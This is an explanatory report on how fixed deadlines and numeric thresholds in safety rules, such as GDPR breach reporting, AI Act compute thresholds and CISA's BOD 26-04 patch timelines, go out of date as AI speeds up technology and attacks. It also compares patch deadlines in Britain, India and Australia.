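# Fixed deadlines and numeric thresholds in safety rules when technology changes speed

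## What a fixed number in a safety rule does and how it goes out of date

Many safety and security rules contain a number. For example, a company has 72 hours to report a data breach, and some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Officials or legislators pick the number to suit the technology they know. The technology then changes, sometimes quickly, but the number stays the same until someone with the authority to change it does.

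In 2026 two of these numbers were moving in opposite directions. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws, down from two weeks, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA BOD 26-04 Mandates 3-Day Patch Window for Federal Agencies*. CISA wrote in the directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), that it did so because attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The EU, meanwhile, was considering extending the deadline for reporting a breach of personal data from 72 hours to 96. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists this among changes meant to make compliance easier.

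The two changes are compatible. A patch deadline limits how long a known vulnerability stays open, while a reporting deadline limits how long an authority stays uninformed, so shortening one is no reason to shorten the other.

### The parts of a numeric rule

A deadline is a fixed time within which a rule requires an action. A threshold is a fixed quantity above or below which a rule applies.

Every deadline also needs a clock start, the event from which the time runs. The 72 hours come from Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* explains that an organisation must tell its data protection regulator about a breach "without undue delay" and, if it can, within 72 hours of learning of it. Because the clock starts when the organisation learns of the breach, a company that takes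 five months to notice an intruder can still report on time. For such a company, the choice of clock start matters far more than adding or removing a day from the deadline.

Thresholds have a different weak point, which is that many of them measure a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk lawmakers care about. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model directly, but a developer can count its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models could do more harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise first filter for choosing which models should face capability tests, reporting duties and incident monitoring.

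Update lag is the time between a number ceasing to fit and a new number taking effect. Usually only the end of that period has a definite date, and people who bear the burden of a rule will date the start differently from people who bear the risk. The lag also includes any wait after the new number is decided. CISA issued its directive on 10 June 2026, but agencies do not have to follow the new timelines until 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use.

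### Why lawmakers write numbers at all

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by writing "promptly" or "reasonable" instead of a number such as "14 days". These words do not go out of date in the same way, because nobody has yet fixed what they require.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set after they act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether the driver's speed was excessive.

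Rules take more work to make than standards, because somebody has to gather the evidence and settle on a figure in advance, including for situations that may never arise. Standards take more work to use, because everyone subject to one must guess what a court or regulator will later decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court must then work out the answer case by case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule, because they can find out more easily what it requires, whereas the content of a standard is decided only after they have acted.

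Choosing a number takes lawmakers effort once, but it saves effort every time somebody applies the rule. Numbers therefore suit situations that recur often and resemble one another, such as patching software. An agency with thousands of machines cannot debate the meaning of "promptly" for each new flaw.

This calculation changes when technology changes speed. If a figure needs resetting every two years, lawmakers must repeat the advance work each time, and between revisions people will follow the outdated figure as easily as they did when it was right. Courts can adapt a standard without an amendment. A court that once accepted a month as prompt can decide that a week was too long once attacks come faster. But courts can do this only after the harm has happened, and only if somebody brings a case.

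Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, and restates the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can be crude or finely graded. CISA's three-day deadline, for example, applies only to flaws that meet four conditions. Such a rule covers fewer harmless cases than a flat limit would, but someone has to check whether each condition holds.

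Drafters can also combine a standard with a number, as Article 33 of the GDPR does. An organisation that knows everything about a breach at hour ten but waits until hour 71 to report it has met the 72-hour deadline, but may still have broken the duty to report without undue delay. The standard therefore keeps some pressure on organisations to act promptly when the number has become too generous, but it doesn't give them more time when the number has become too tight.

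### Four ways a number stops fitting

In the simplest case, a fixed number goes out of date because the quantity the rule measures grows past it. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had counted 33 publicly known models at or above that level.

The hazard can also speed up while the deadline stays the same. A two-week patch deadline protects a system only if attackers take longer than two weeks to start using the flaw. Security researchers call this interval the "time to exploit", measured from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use by attackers. It is negative when the attack came first, in which case no patch deadline would have prevented that first attack.

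A proxy can become a poor measure of the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, better optimisation and new model designs yield more capability from the same compute. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so a new model can fall below the threshold even if it is as capable as the models the threshold once caught. Reasoning models, which spend extra compute while they work on an answer, further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from a model's benchmark scores, with an average error of about a factor of two. It gave up on that method for OpenAI's o1 because the extra compute used in answering also affects the scores.

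Lastly, the people bound by a number may become unable to comply with it. When CISA issued its directive, it cited the speed of attacks and the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI helps people find, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. More vulnerabilities mean more patches for the same staff. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Organisations fully fixed 38% of vulnerabilities in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025, according to figures from Verizon's annual breach report cited by the security company Tenable. A rising workload could explain the decline, but so could neglect.

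A fixed number can become too lax, too strict, or both at once. A patch deadline, for example, becomes too lax when attacks get faster and too strict when there are many more new flaws to patch. If AI is causing both changes, no single deadline will fit, and the obvious solution is to set a short deadline for a few flaws and a longer one for the rest.

Compute thresholds have a similar problem. As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers models that have become ordinary, and as efficiency improves, it misses smaller models that have become capable. Raising the threshold exempts the ordinary models but misses more of the capable small ones. Lowering it does the reverse, so neither change makes compute a better proxy for capability.

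### How long a threshold lasts

Growth past a threshold is the easiest of these failures to work out in advance. Suppose that the threshold is L, that the measured quantity is now x, and that the quantity doubles every d years. After t years it has reached x × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to L and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = d × log2(L/x)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's value, x, and the threshold, L, and each doubling takes d years. If L is ten times x, the quantity reaches the threshold after about 3.3 doublings, which takes about 3.3 years if it doubles every year and 1.7 years if it doubles every six months.

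Multiplying L by ten adds d × log2(10) to the crossing time, whatever L was before. With yearly doubling that is another 3.3 years, and with half-yearly doubling another 1.7. Generous headroom therefore buys less than it seems to:

| Threshold as a multiple of today's value | Years until crossed, doubling every year | Years until crossed, doubling every half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
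| 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If a quantity doubles every six months, a threshold meant to last twenty years would have to be set at about a trillion times today's value, and it would apply to nothing during those twenty years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, which means it doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, the largest runs would reach a threshold set at ten times their current compute in about eighteen months.

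The formula can be tested against past training runs. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^26 was then 4.8 times higher, or 2.25 doublings away, so the formula predicts a crossing in spring 2024. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, almost a year later than predicted. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same trend projects 3.9 × 10^26 for that month. The trend was therefore about right on the size of the largest runs, but the predicted date was wrong because the record rises in jumps, one very large training run at a time. Lawmakers should treat the predicted crossing date as approximate.

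The formula also covers only the first model to cross the threshold. More models follow, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also forecasts that any static threshold will capture more models each year.

If a measured quantity doubles every d years and replacing a threshold takes T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. Over a two-year delay, it grows fourfold if it doubles every year and sixteenfold if it doubles every six months. A new threshold that was right when the process began will be wrong by that factor when it takes effect, unless the drafters allowed for this growth.

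### Ways of changing a number

Lawmakers have seven main ways to update a number, and some of them require a decision about updating when the rule is first written.

- *Amendment by the legislature* means that the body that made the law passes another one to change it. The 96-hour proposal needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit. The European Commission published it in November 2025. Eleven months later, as White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported, the Council had settled its position and talks were waiting for Parliament's.
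- *Delegated power* is authority that a legislature gives to an agency or commission to change part of a law. CISA could move to three days without a vote in Congress because a statute authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to develop binding directives for federal agencies.
- *Indexing* ties a number to a published measure, such as a price index, so that it changes without a new decision.
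- A *scheduled review* is a duty to reconsider a number by a set date, with or without power to change it. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists a review of the AI Act for 2029. Three years of growth at Epoch AI's rate would multiply the largest training runs about a hundredfold.
- A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- *A list the rule refers to* lets an agency change what a rule covers while the wording stays the same. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, works this way: a new entry can shorten the deadline for that flaw. The list has a lag of its own, and Wiley Rein notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed.
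- *A timetable of future values* sets several numbers at once, each with its own start date, such as 60 days from next January and 30 days from the January after.

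## Patch deadlines for US federal agencies, from weeks to three days

US civilian agencies have had numeric patch deadlines since 2015, when the deadline was 30 days. CISA has changed the rules three times since, in 2019, 2021 and 2026.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files or run commands. An exploit is a technique or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the product, usually from its maker, that removes the flaw. Once a patch is published, attackers can also use it to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a number in a shared register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so security staff call them CVEs.

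CISA sets these deadlines in binding operational directives (BODs), which do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

### From 30 days to two weeks

The 2015 directive, BOD 15-01, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems, counted from the weekly report in which the Department of Homeland Security listed what its scanners had found. In April 2019 CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced this with 15 calendar days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 for high-severity ones. CISA said attackers were taking less time to exploit newly discovered flaws. The labels "critical" and "high" came from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

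CISA also began counting the deadline from when its scanner first detected a flaw, instead of from the weekly report. Agencies therefore lost the days before they heard about a problem, although from June 2019 CISA sent alerts within 24 hours of detection. Because CISA ran the scanner, an agency could not gain time by searching its own systems less often. An agency could still hide flaws by blocking the scanner's addresses, and CISA ordered agencies to unblock them. Seven years later, IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reported that many agencies had blocked those addresses and that CISA was again requiring them to stop.

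A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easily attackers could exploit it, but not whether they are exploiting it. CISA estimated in 2021 that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Many critical flaws had been exploited only in laboratories, while some of the most damaging attacks had chained several flaws with lower scores.

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it. The agency committed to adding each flaw within 24 hours of learning of the evidence. Each entry has its own due date. Under BOD 22-01, this was normally two weeks after the flaw was added, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could set an earlier date where it saw a grave risk to the government.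 It gave no waivers, so an agency that could not patch a device in time had to take it off the network.

The shortest standard deadline fell only from 15 days to 14 between 2019 and 2021. The bigger change was that flaws in internal servers, which BOD 19-02 had never covered, now had a deadline too if attackers were known to be using them. BOD 19-02 stayed in force for internet-facing systems alongside the catalogue.

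### The four questions in BOD 26-04

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both directives with BOD 26-04. An agency now asks four questions about each vulnerability on each machine:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

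CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, and each agency must answer the first itself. The CVSS score no longer affects the deadline.

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the outcome for each. CERT/CC is a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where the method behind the directive originated. In the table, "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an intruder has already used the flaw.

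| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, internal | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

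Any three of the four risk factors are enough for a three-day deadline. Some early accounts got this wrong. Dawson's *Three days to remediate* limited the deadline to flaws with all four factors. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applied it to every KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control, but the agency has 14 days to fix such a flaw if the machine is internal and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

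A KEV listing alone triggers a 14-day deadline, but if the prospect of total control is the only one of the four factors present, the agency can still wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, whenever that is. CISA therefore gives more weight to proof that attackers are using a flaw than to the harm it could do. Two weeks used to be the normal deadline for a KEV flaw and is now the longest one available.

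The directive also gives heavy weight to public exposure, and CISA has acknowledged that it concentrates on the edge of the network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"*, CISA's reason is that intruders who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which patches do not fix. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objected that the four questions treat each flaw in isolation and leave out whether the affected machine gives an attacker a route to administrator accounts elsewhere.

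### Two flaws worked through the table

The day after it issued the directive, CISA added a flaw in Ivanti Sentry to the catalogue. Sentry is a gateway between employees' phones and an organisation's servers. According to the security newsletter ENKVA, the flaw (CVE-2026-10520) let a remote attacker run commands with the highest privileges without logging in, and it had the maximum severity score of 10.

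The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control, so it has two of the four risk factors on any network. If the agency's gateway faces the internet, the flaw has a third, and the agency has three days to patch it and check for intruders. Taking the gateway off the public internet would extend the deadline to 14 days if attackers cannot automate the exploit. If they can, the flaw still has three factors, so the deadline stays at three days.

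CISA listed the flaw on Thursday 11 June with a due date of Sunday 14 June. Agencies therefore had three days for this entry, almost six months before they had to apply the whole table.

In a hypothetical case, a flaw in a records system that only staff can reach would give an attacker complete control, but each attack needs careful work by hand and nobody has seen one yet. The agency can leave this flaw until the next upgrade. If CISA then learns of an attack on another organisation and adds the flaw to the catalogue, the agency has 14 days to fix it. If the agency had also opened the system to the internet so that staff could work from home, it would have three days and would have to check for intruders.

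Deadlines can also lengthen, so an agency that cannot patch in time can gain time by making the machine harder to attack. If an exposed machine has an unlisted flaw that attackers can exploit automatically and that gives them total control, the agency has three days to fix it, or 60 if it takes the machine off the internet. Inside Privacy notes that CISA intends the timelines to shift in this way as the facts change.

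### What has to happen within three days

The three days are calendar days, so weekends and holidays count. An agency that learned of the Ivanti flaw on Thursday morning had two working days to fix it. In *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, Carpenter (2026) expects companies that announce serious flaws on Fridays to become very unpopular. He also thinks large organisations will struggle if a committee has to approve each change to their systems.

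It is less clear when the deadline period starts than how long it lasts. According to Dawson, who works for the Linux company CIQ, the period starts with the KEV listing or on the day an agency finds the flaw and records it on a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. It does not start with the release of a patch, and Dawson warns that a listing can come days or weeks before a tested patch. CIQ sells products to address that gap. The gap may also be shorter than he suggests, since under BOD 22-01 CISA listed a flaw only when there was a clear way to deal with it, though that need not be a patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

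If Dawson is right about when the clock starts, an agency that rarely scans its systems gets more time to fix an unlisted flaw, because its clock starts later. In 2019, CISA prevented this by starting the clock when its own scanner first detected a flaw. The directive now relies instead on agencies to keep a continuous record of which machines outsiders can reach. Agencies that do not report this record automatically must send it to CISA every seven days, an interval longer than the shortest patch deadline.

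For three of the 16 combinations the agency must also carry out "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether somebody has already broken in. All three involve a KEV flaw that gives total control. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. The order of work matters as well, because restarting a machine to install a patch can erase evidence held in its memory. CISA's implementation guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, recommends a schedule that runs from the KEV listing:

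- *Within 2 hours*, work out whether the flaw needs triage and call in the response team.
- *From 2 to 24 hours*, save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, then apply critical patches.
- *From 6 to 24 hours*, begin to contain the affected systems.
- *From 24 to 48 hours*, analyse the evidence for signs of an intruder.
- *From 48 to 72 hours*, write a report and decide whether to escalate.

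CISA left the term vague. IANS Research expects most agencies to search their logs for known traces of an attack, which is much less work than a full investigation.

Agencies also need answers to the four questions to know which deadline applies. CISA wrote in the directive that it publishes its three answers for every CVE. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck disputes this in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. He put the coverage at 45.8% of CVEs, which would leave agencies to judge automation and impact themselves for more than half. VulnCheck sells the missing ratings, so it has a financial interest in this claim, but Carpenter also wrote that the ratings had not traditionally covered all CVEs and that few, if any, commercial scanning tools could use them.

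A missing rating can change the deadline. An agency has three days to patch an unlisted flaw that gives attackers total control of an exposed machine if they can automate the exploit, and 14 days if they cannot. Without a rating, an overworked team has a reason to decide that they cannot. FedRAMP removed that incentive for cloud providers by requiring them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

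### The executive order and the start date

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a week before the directive came out. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* reports that CISA presented the directive as part of the order's effort to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. CISA also said it was responding to agencies that wanted help deciding which KEV flaws to fix first. They needed that help because BOD 22-01 gave most flaws in the catalogue the same two-week deadline, which had little to do with AI.

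Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies, and they have until 7 December to start meeting the new deadlines. During this 180-day transition, CISA still allows agencies weeks to fix most flaws, even though it has told them that weeks are too long. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of the directive, called the period "a good runway" for agencies that had never done forensic triage.

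FedRAMP reacted within six days. It had planned to make its own new vulnerability rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. After that date it will revoke the certification of any provider that does not follow the rules.

Most providers certified under the older FedRAMP process scanned for vulnerabilities once a month. A flaw that appeared the day after a scan could go unnoticed for about four weeks, and a three-day deadline does little good until the provider finds the flaw. FedRAMP concluded that monthly scanning could not give agencies the assurance they now need.

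FedRAMP could move this fast because it only had to bring forward a date in existing rules. It had published a first draft in August 2025 and tested the rules with providers from February to May 2026. It also lets providers reduce the danger first, for example by making a flaw unreachable from the internet, and they may then not need to fix the flaw completely.

### How much time attackers leave

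Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculates a mean time to exploit. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 in 2025, meaning that, on average, the first attack came a week before the patch. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, found that about 29% of those it identified in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published.

CISA gave a higher figure in the questions and answers attached to BOD 22-01. Of the CVEs that attackers had exploited, 42% were in use on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. Set beside VulnCheck's 29%, this would suggest that attackers became slower while Mandiant's mean fell below zero. The figures are not comparable, for several reasons:

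- Each organisation counts different flaws. Garrity says that VulnCheck often has evidence of an attack days, months or even years before CISA lists the flaw.
- The starting point can be the release of a patch, the first public mention of a flaw or the publication of its CVE record, and these may be weeks apart.
- Some trackers need a confirmed victim before they record an attack, while others accept an attempt against a decoy machine.
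- Recent years can look faster than they were. If a tracker groups flaws by year of disclosure, the latest year includes only those that attackers have exploited so far, and the slow cases are still to come.

A mean that includes attacks before disclosure is also hard to interpret, because very different attack timings can produce the same mean. If attackers exploit four of ten flaws 40 days before the patch and the other six 15 days after it, the mean is (4 × −40 + 6 × 15) / 10, or minus 7 days. The mean is the same if they exploit all ten seven days before the patch. An agency that patches within two weeks of release would be ahead of the first attack on six flaws in the first case, but no deadline would put it ahead on any in the second.

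Mandiant's mean could therefore have fallen because attackers now exploit patched flaws sooner, because they find more flaws before the makers do, or both. Only the first is a reason for a shorter deadline. Better detection, and designs that limit what an intruder can reach, would help against attacks that come before the patch. To choose between 14 days and three, CISA would need to know how many flaws are first attacked between day three and day 14.

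In CISA's older figures, 50% of exploited flaws were in use within two days and 75% within 28, so at most 25% were first attacked between day three and day 14. If a patch is available on the day of disclosure and agencies use all the time they have, cutting the deadline from 14 days to three would let them patch before the first attack on at most a quarter of exploited flaws. It would make no difference for the 42% that attackers were using on the first day.

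This calculation leaves out the main benefit of a short deadline, which is protecting organisations that attackers have not reached yet. A flaw enters the KEV catalogue only after somebody has used it, so a deadline that runs from the listing always starts too late to prevent the first attack. The benefit depends on how quickly attackers move from their first few victims to everyone else, which time to exploit does not measure. CISA has good reason to ask about automation, because it makes attacking many targets at once easier. Butera told reporters, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, that defenders cannot take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk.

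Only one of the 16 combinations sets a three-day deadline before CISA has confirmed any attack. It covers exposed machines with an unlisted flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control. In this case, an agency that acts quickly can patch the flaw before the first attack.

AI probably explains only part of the increase in speed. CISA was already citing shorter intervals in 2019, before attackers had capable AI tools, and Carpenter points out that vulnerabilities have been increasing and attacks getting faster for decades.

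### Whether agencies can patch in three days

Organisations were taking longer to patch while attackers were getting faster. Verizon's 2026 breach report put the median time to fully patch a vulnerability at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The share of KEV flaws that organisations fully fixed fell to 26% in 2025. Two CISA officials cited the decline when they introduced the directive, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

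A median of 43 days is about 14 times the new deadline, but the two numbers describe different tasks. Verizon measured how long organisations took to fully patch each flaw, and most of them had no legal duty to patch quickly. CISA wants three-day fixes only for a selected group of flaws. Verizon's data also end in October 2025, more than seven months before the directive, so they describe the problem CISA faced but can't show whether the directive works.

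CISA responds to doubts about capacity by saying that agencies can put off most of their patching. It examined one large agency and found that 1% of the vulnerabilities there needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera expects agencies to use the time they save on minor flaws to fix the urgent ones faster.

This evidence comes from a single agency, and 1% can still be a lot of work. At that rate, an agency with 200,000 open vulnerabilities across its machines would have 2,000 in the three-day group. They would arrive unevenly, because one new KEV listing can affect hundreds of machines on the same day. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. In a LinkedIn comment that CyberScoop quoted, he said he doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace today.

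Allowing agencies to defer fixes also reduces their work less than it seems to. BOD 22-01 never required agencies to fix every CVE, and BOD 19-02 applied only to internet-facing systems. Neither directive set a deadline for unlisted flaws on internal machines, so permission to leave these until the next upgrade helps only agencies whose own policies were stricter. BOD 26-04 even adds work for some of these flaws, because agencies now have a 60-day deadline for those that attackers can exploit automatically. Agencies get the clearest relief on internet-facing machines, where they now have 60 days to fix an unlisted flaw if it gives attackers only partial control and can't be exploited automatically. They previously had 30 days if the flaw's severity score was high and 15 if it was critical.

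Butera was more confident than Beardsley. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reported his view that agencies can meet the deadline despite deep cuts to their budgets and staff. The threat alone would have justified a shorter deadline, and guidance in India goes as low as 12 hours, but he said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours partly because it thought agencies could manage it.

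CISA has few ways to make agencies comply if they miss the deadline. SecurityWeek noted that BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late. Under BOD 19-02, CISA sent a late agency a partly completed plan to fill in and could raise the matter with its leadership. CISA has said it will monitor compliance with the new directive and support agencies that need help. Cloud providers face a harsher consequence than the agencies they serve, because FedRAMP can take away their certification and with it their federal business.

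CISA has also promised to review BOD 26-04 and to update its guidance on a rolling basis. Carpenter welcomed a commitment to regular reviews based on data about results. CISA made a weaker promise in BOD 22-01, a review "as necessary" with no date, and that directive's two-week default lasted more than four and a half years.

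## Patch deadlines in Britain, India and industry standards

Other bodies facing the same attackers as CISA chose very different deadlines. In 2026 Britain's cyber security agency kept its 14-day deadline and enforced it more strictly. That year India's agency advised organisations to deal with the worst flaws within 12 hours. North American power companies could take up to 70 days to decide what to do about a new patch. Much of the variation comes from how easily organisations can patch and what happens to them if they miss the deadline.

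### Britain kept 14 days and enforced it

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic protections against cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the requirements and a company called IASME runs the scheme. Certification is voluntary, but the government requires it for some of its contracts. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a record 61,430 certificates, 20% more than the year before.

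The current version of the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, 3.3 (2026), requires an organisation to install an update within 14 days of its release if the vendor calls the flaw it fixes critical or high-risk, if the flaw's severity score is 7 or above, or if the vendor gives no severity. When one update fixes several flaws, the deadline applies to the whole update if any of them is serious. In a footnote, the NCSC explains that a longer period would be a serious security risk and that a shorter one "may not be practical".

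The NCSC and IASME review the scheme every year, but the 14-day deadline has not changed for some time. URM Consulting's *What are the Cyber Essentials Plus patching requirements?* describes the same deadline, with the same severity tests, as applying from January 2022.

In 2026, Cyber Essentials changed the penalty for missing its 14-day deadline for installing serious updates. The assessment has two questions on whether an organisation meets the deadline, one for operating systems and firmware and the other for applications. From 27 April, a "no" to either question fails the whole assessment (*Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026*, 2026). Organisations that had already opened an assessment account had six months to certify under the old version.

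IASME's *Important Update* (2026) gives a reason to work on enforcement before shortening the deadline. In Cyber Essentials Plus, the scheme's higher level, an assessor tests a random sample of devices. IASME's audits found that a few organisations, when told that updates were missing, had installed them only on the sampled devices. A three-day deadline would not have protected the devices they never patched. Assessors now test a second random sample as well, and an organisation that fails again also loses its basic certificate.

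On 1 May, four days after the new marking began, the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that skilled people using AI could now exploit decades of neglected software problems at scale. By November the agency's head, Richard Horne, was citing vendors that fixed hundreds of flaws in one update and more than a thousand fixes in a month for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Martin (2026) added in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though Martin (2026) noted in *UK cyber agency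 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using no new kinds of weakness.

The NCSC's advice is much stricter than its certificate. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC's Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) lists recommended periods from five days for internet-facing services to 14 days for internal systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC told IT teams on 1 December 2026 to patch within hours, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Adkins's *How quickly should you install security updates?* applies the advice to patch within hours to internet-facing systems and contrasts it with the certificate's 14 days.

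The two numbers can coexist because an organisation must meet the 14-day limit to get or keep its certificate, while "hours" is advice it can follow as far as it can manage. If the NCSC made "hours" a condition of Cyber Essentials, a small firm whose IT contractor visits once a week would have to fail, leave the scheme or give a false answer. False answers are a real possibility because the basic certificate rests on self-assessment. However, if the limit stays at 14 days, a certified firm may believe it is patching fast enough.

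### India's 12 hours are guidance

India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, published its 38-page *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) on 25 May. It sets out five timelines:

- *12 hours "where feasible"* for flaws that attackers are known to be using, on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems.
- *1 day* for critical flaws that outsiders can reach.
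- *1 day* for known exploited flaws on internal systems, unless the organisation has put other protections in place and documented them.
- *3 days* for critical flaws on high-value internal systems.
- *5 days* for high-severity flaws, depending on the organisation's priorities.

CERT-In attaches "where feasible" only to the 12-hour timeline, but it calls all five timelines "indicative" and encourages organisations to adopt the blueprint according to their own risks. The Hacker News nevertheless described the guidelines as "requiring" organisations to patch within 12 hours of a flaw "being flagged". CERT-In's table gives no starting point for the timelines. The release of a patch, the first known attack and the organisation's discovery of the flaw can be days apart, so a company could meet the 12-hour target counting from one of these events and miss it by a week counting from another.

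CERT-In chose to issue advice on patching, although the law firm JSA (2026) notes that India's Information Technology Act empowers it to issue directions. CERT-In already has a direction that requires organisations to report incidents within six hours.

Advice can still acquire legal weight. Walia, Chandra and Prakash (2026), lawyers who reviewed CERT-In's blueprint for Indian companies, accept that it is not binding but recommend treating it as a sign of what regulators will come to expect. If a company suffers a breach, a court could use the blueprint's figure to judge whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

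### Australia, payment cards and the power grid

Australia's Essential Eight, written by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is a set of eight basic protections with three maturity levels. Federal departments must reach the second level, but for most other organisations it is advice. Under the November 2023 edition, organisations must patch an internet-facing service within 48 hours of a patch's release if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, and within two weeks otherwise. At the second level, that edition also extended the deadline for patching operating systems on internal machines from two weeks to a month. Like CISA, ASD gave organisations less time to patch exposed systems and more time to patch the rest.

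Even a 48-hour patch deadline may now be too long. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) reported in *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, a critical alert of 17 November 2026, that attackers had exploited some flaws within 48 hours of a patch or mitigation advice appearing. It told organisations to expect shorter timeframes. ASD has also warned that it is no longer safe to assume attackers will lag many months behind the most capable AI models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

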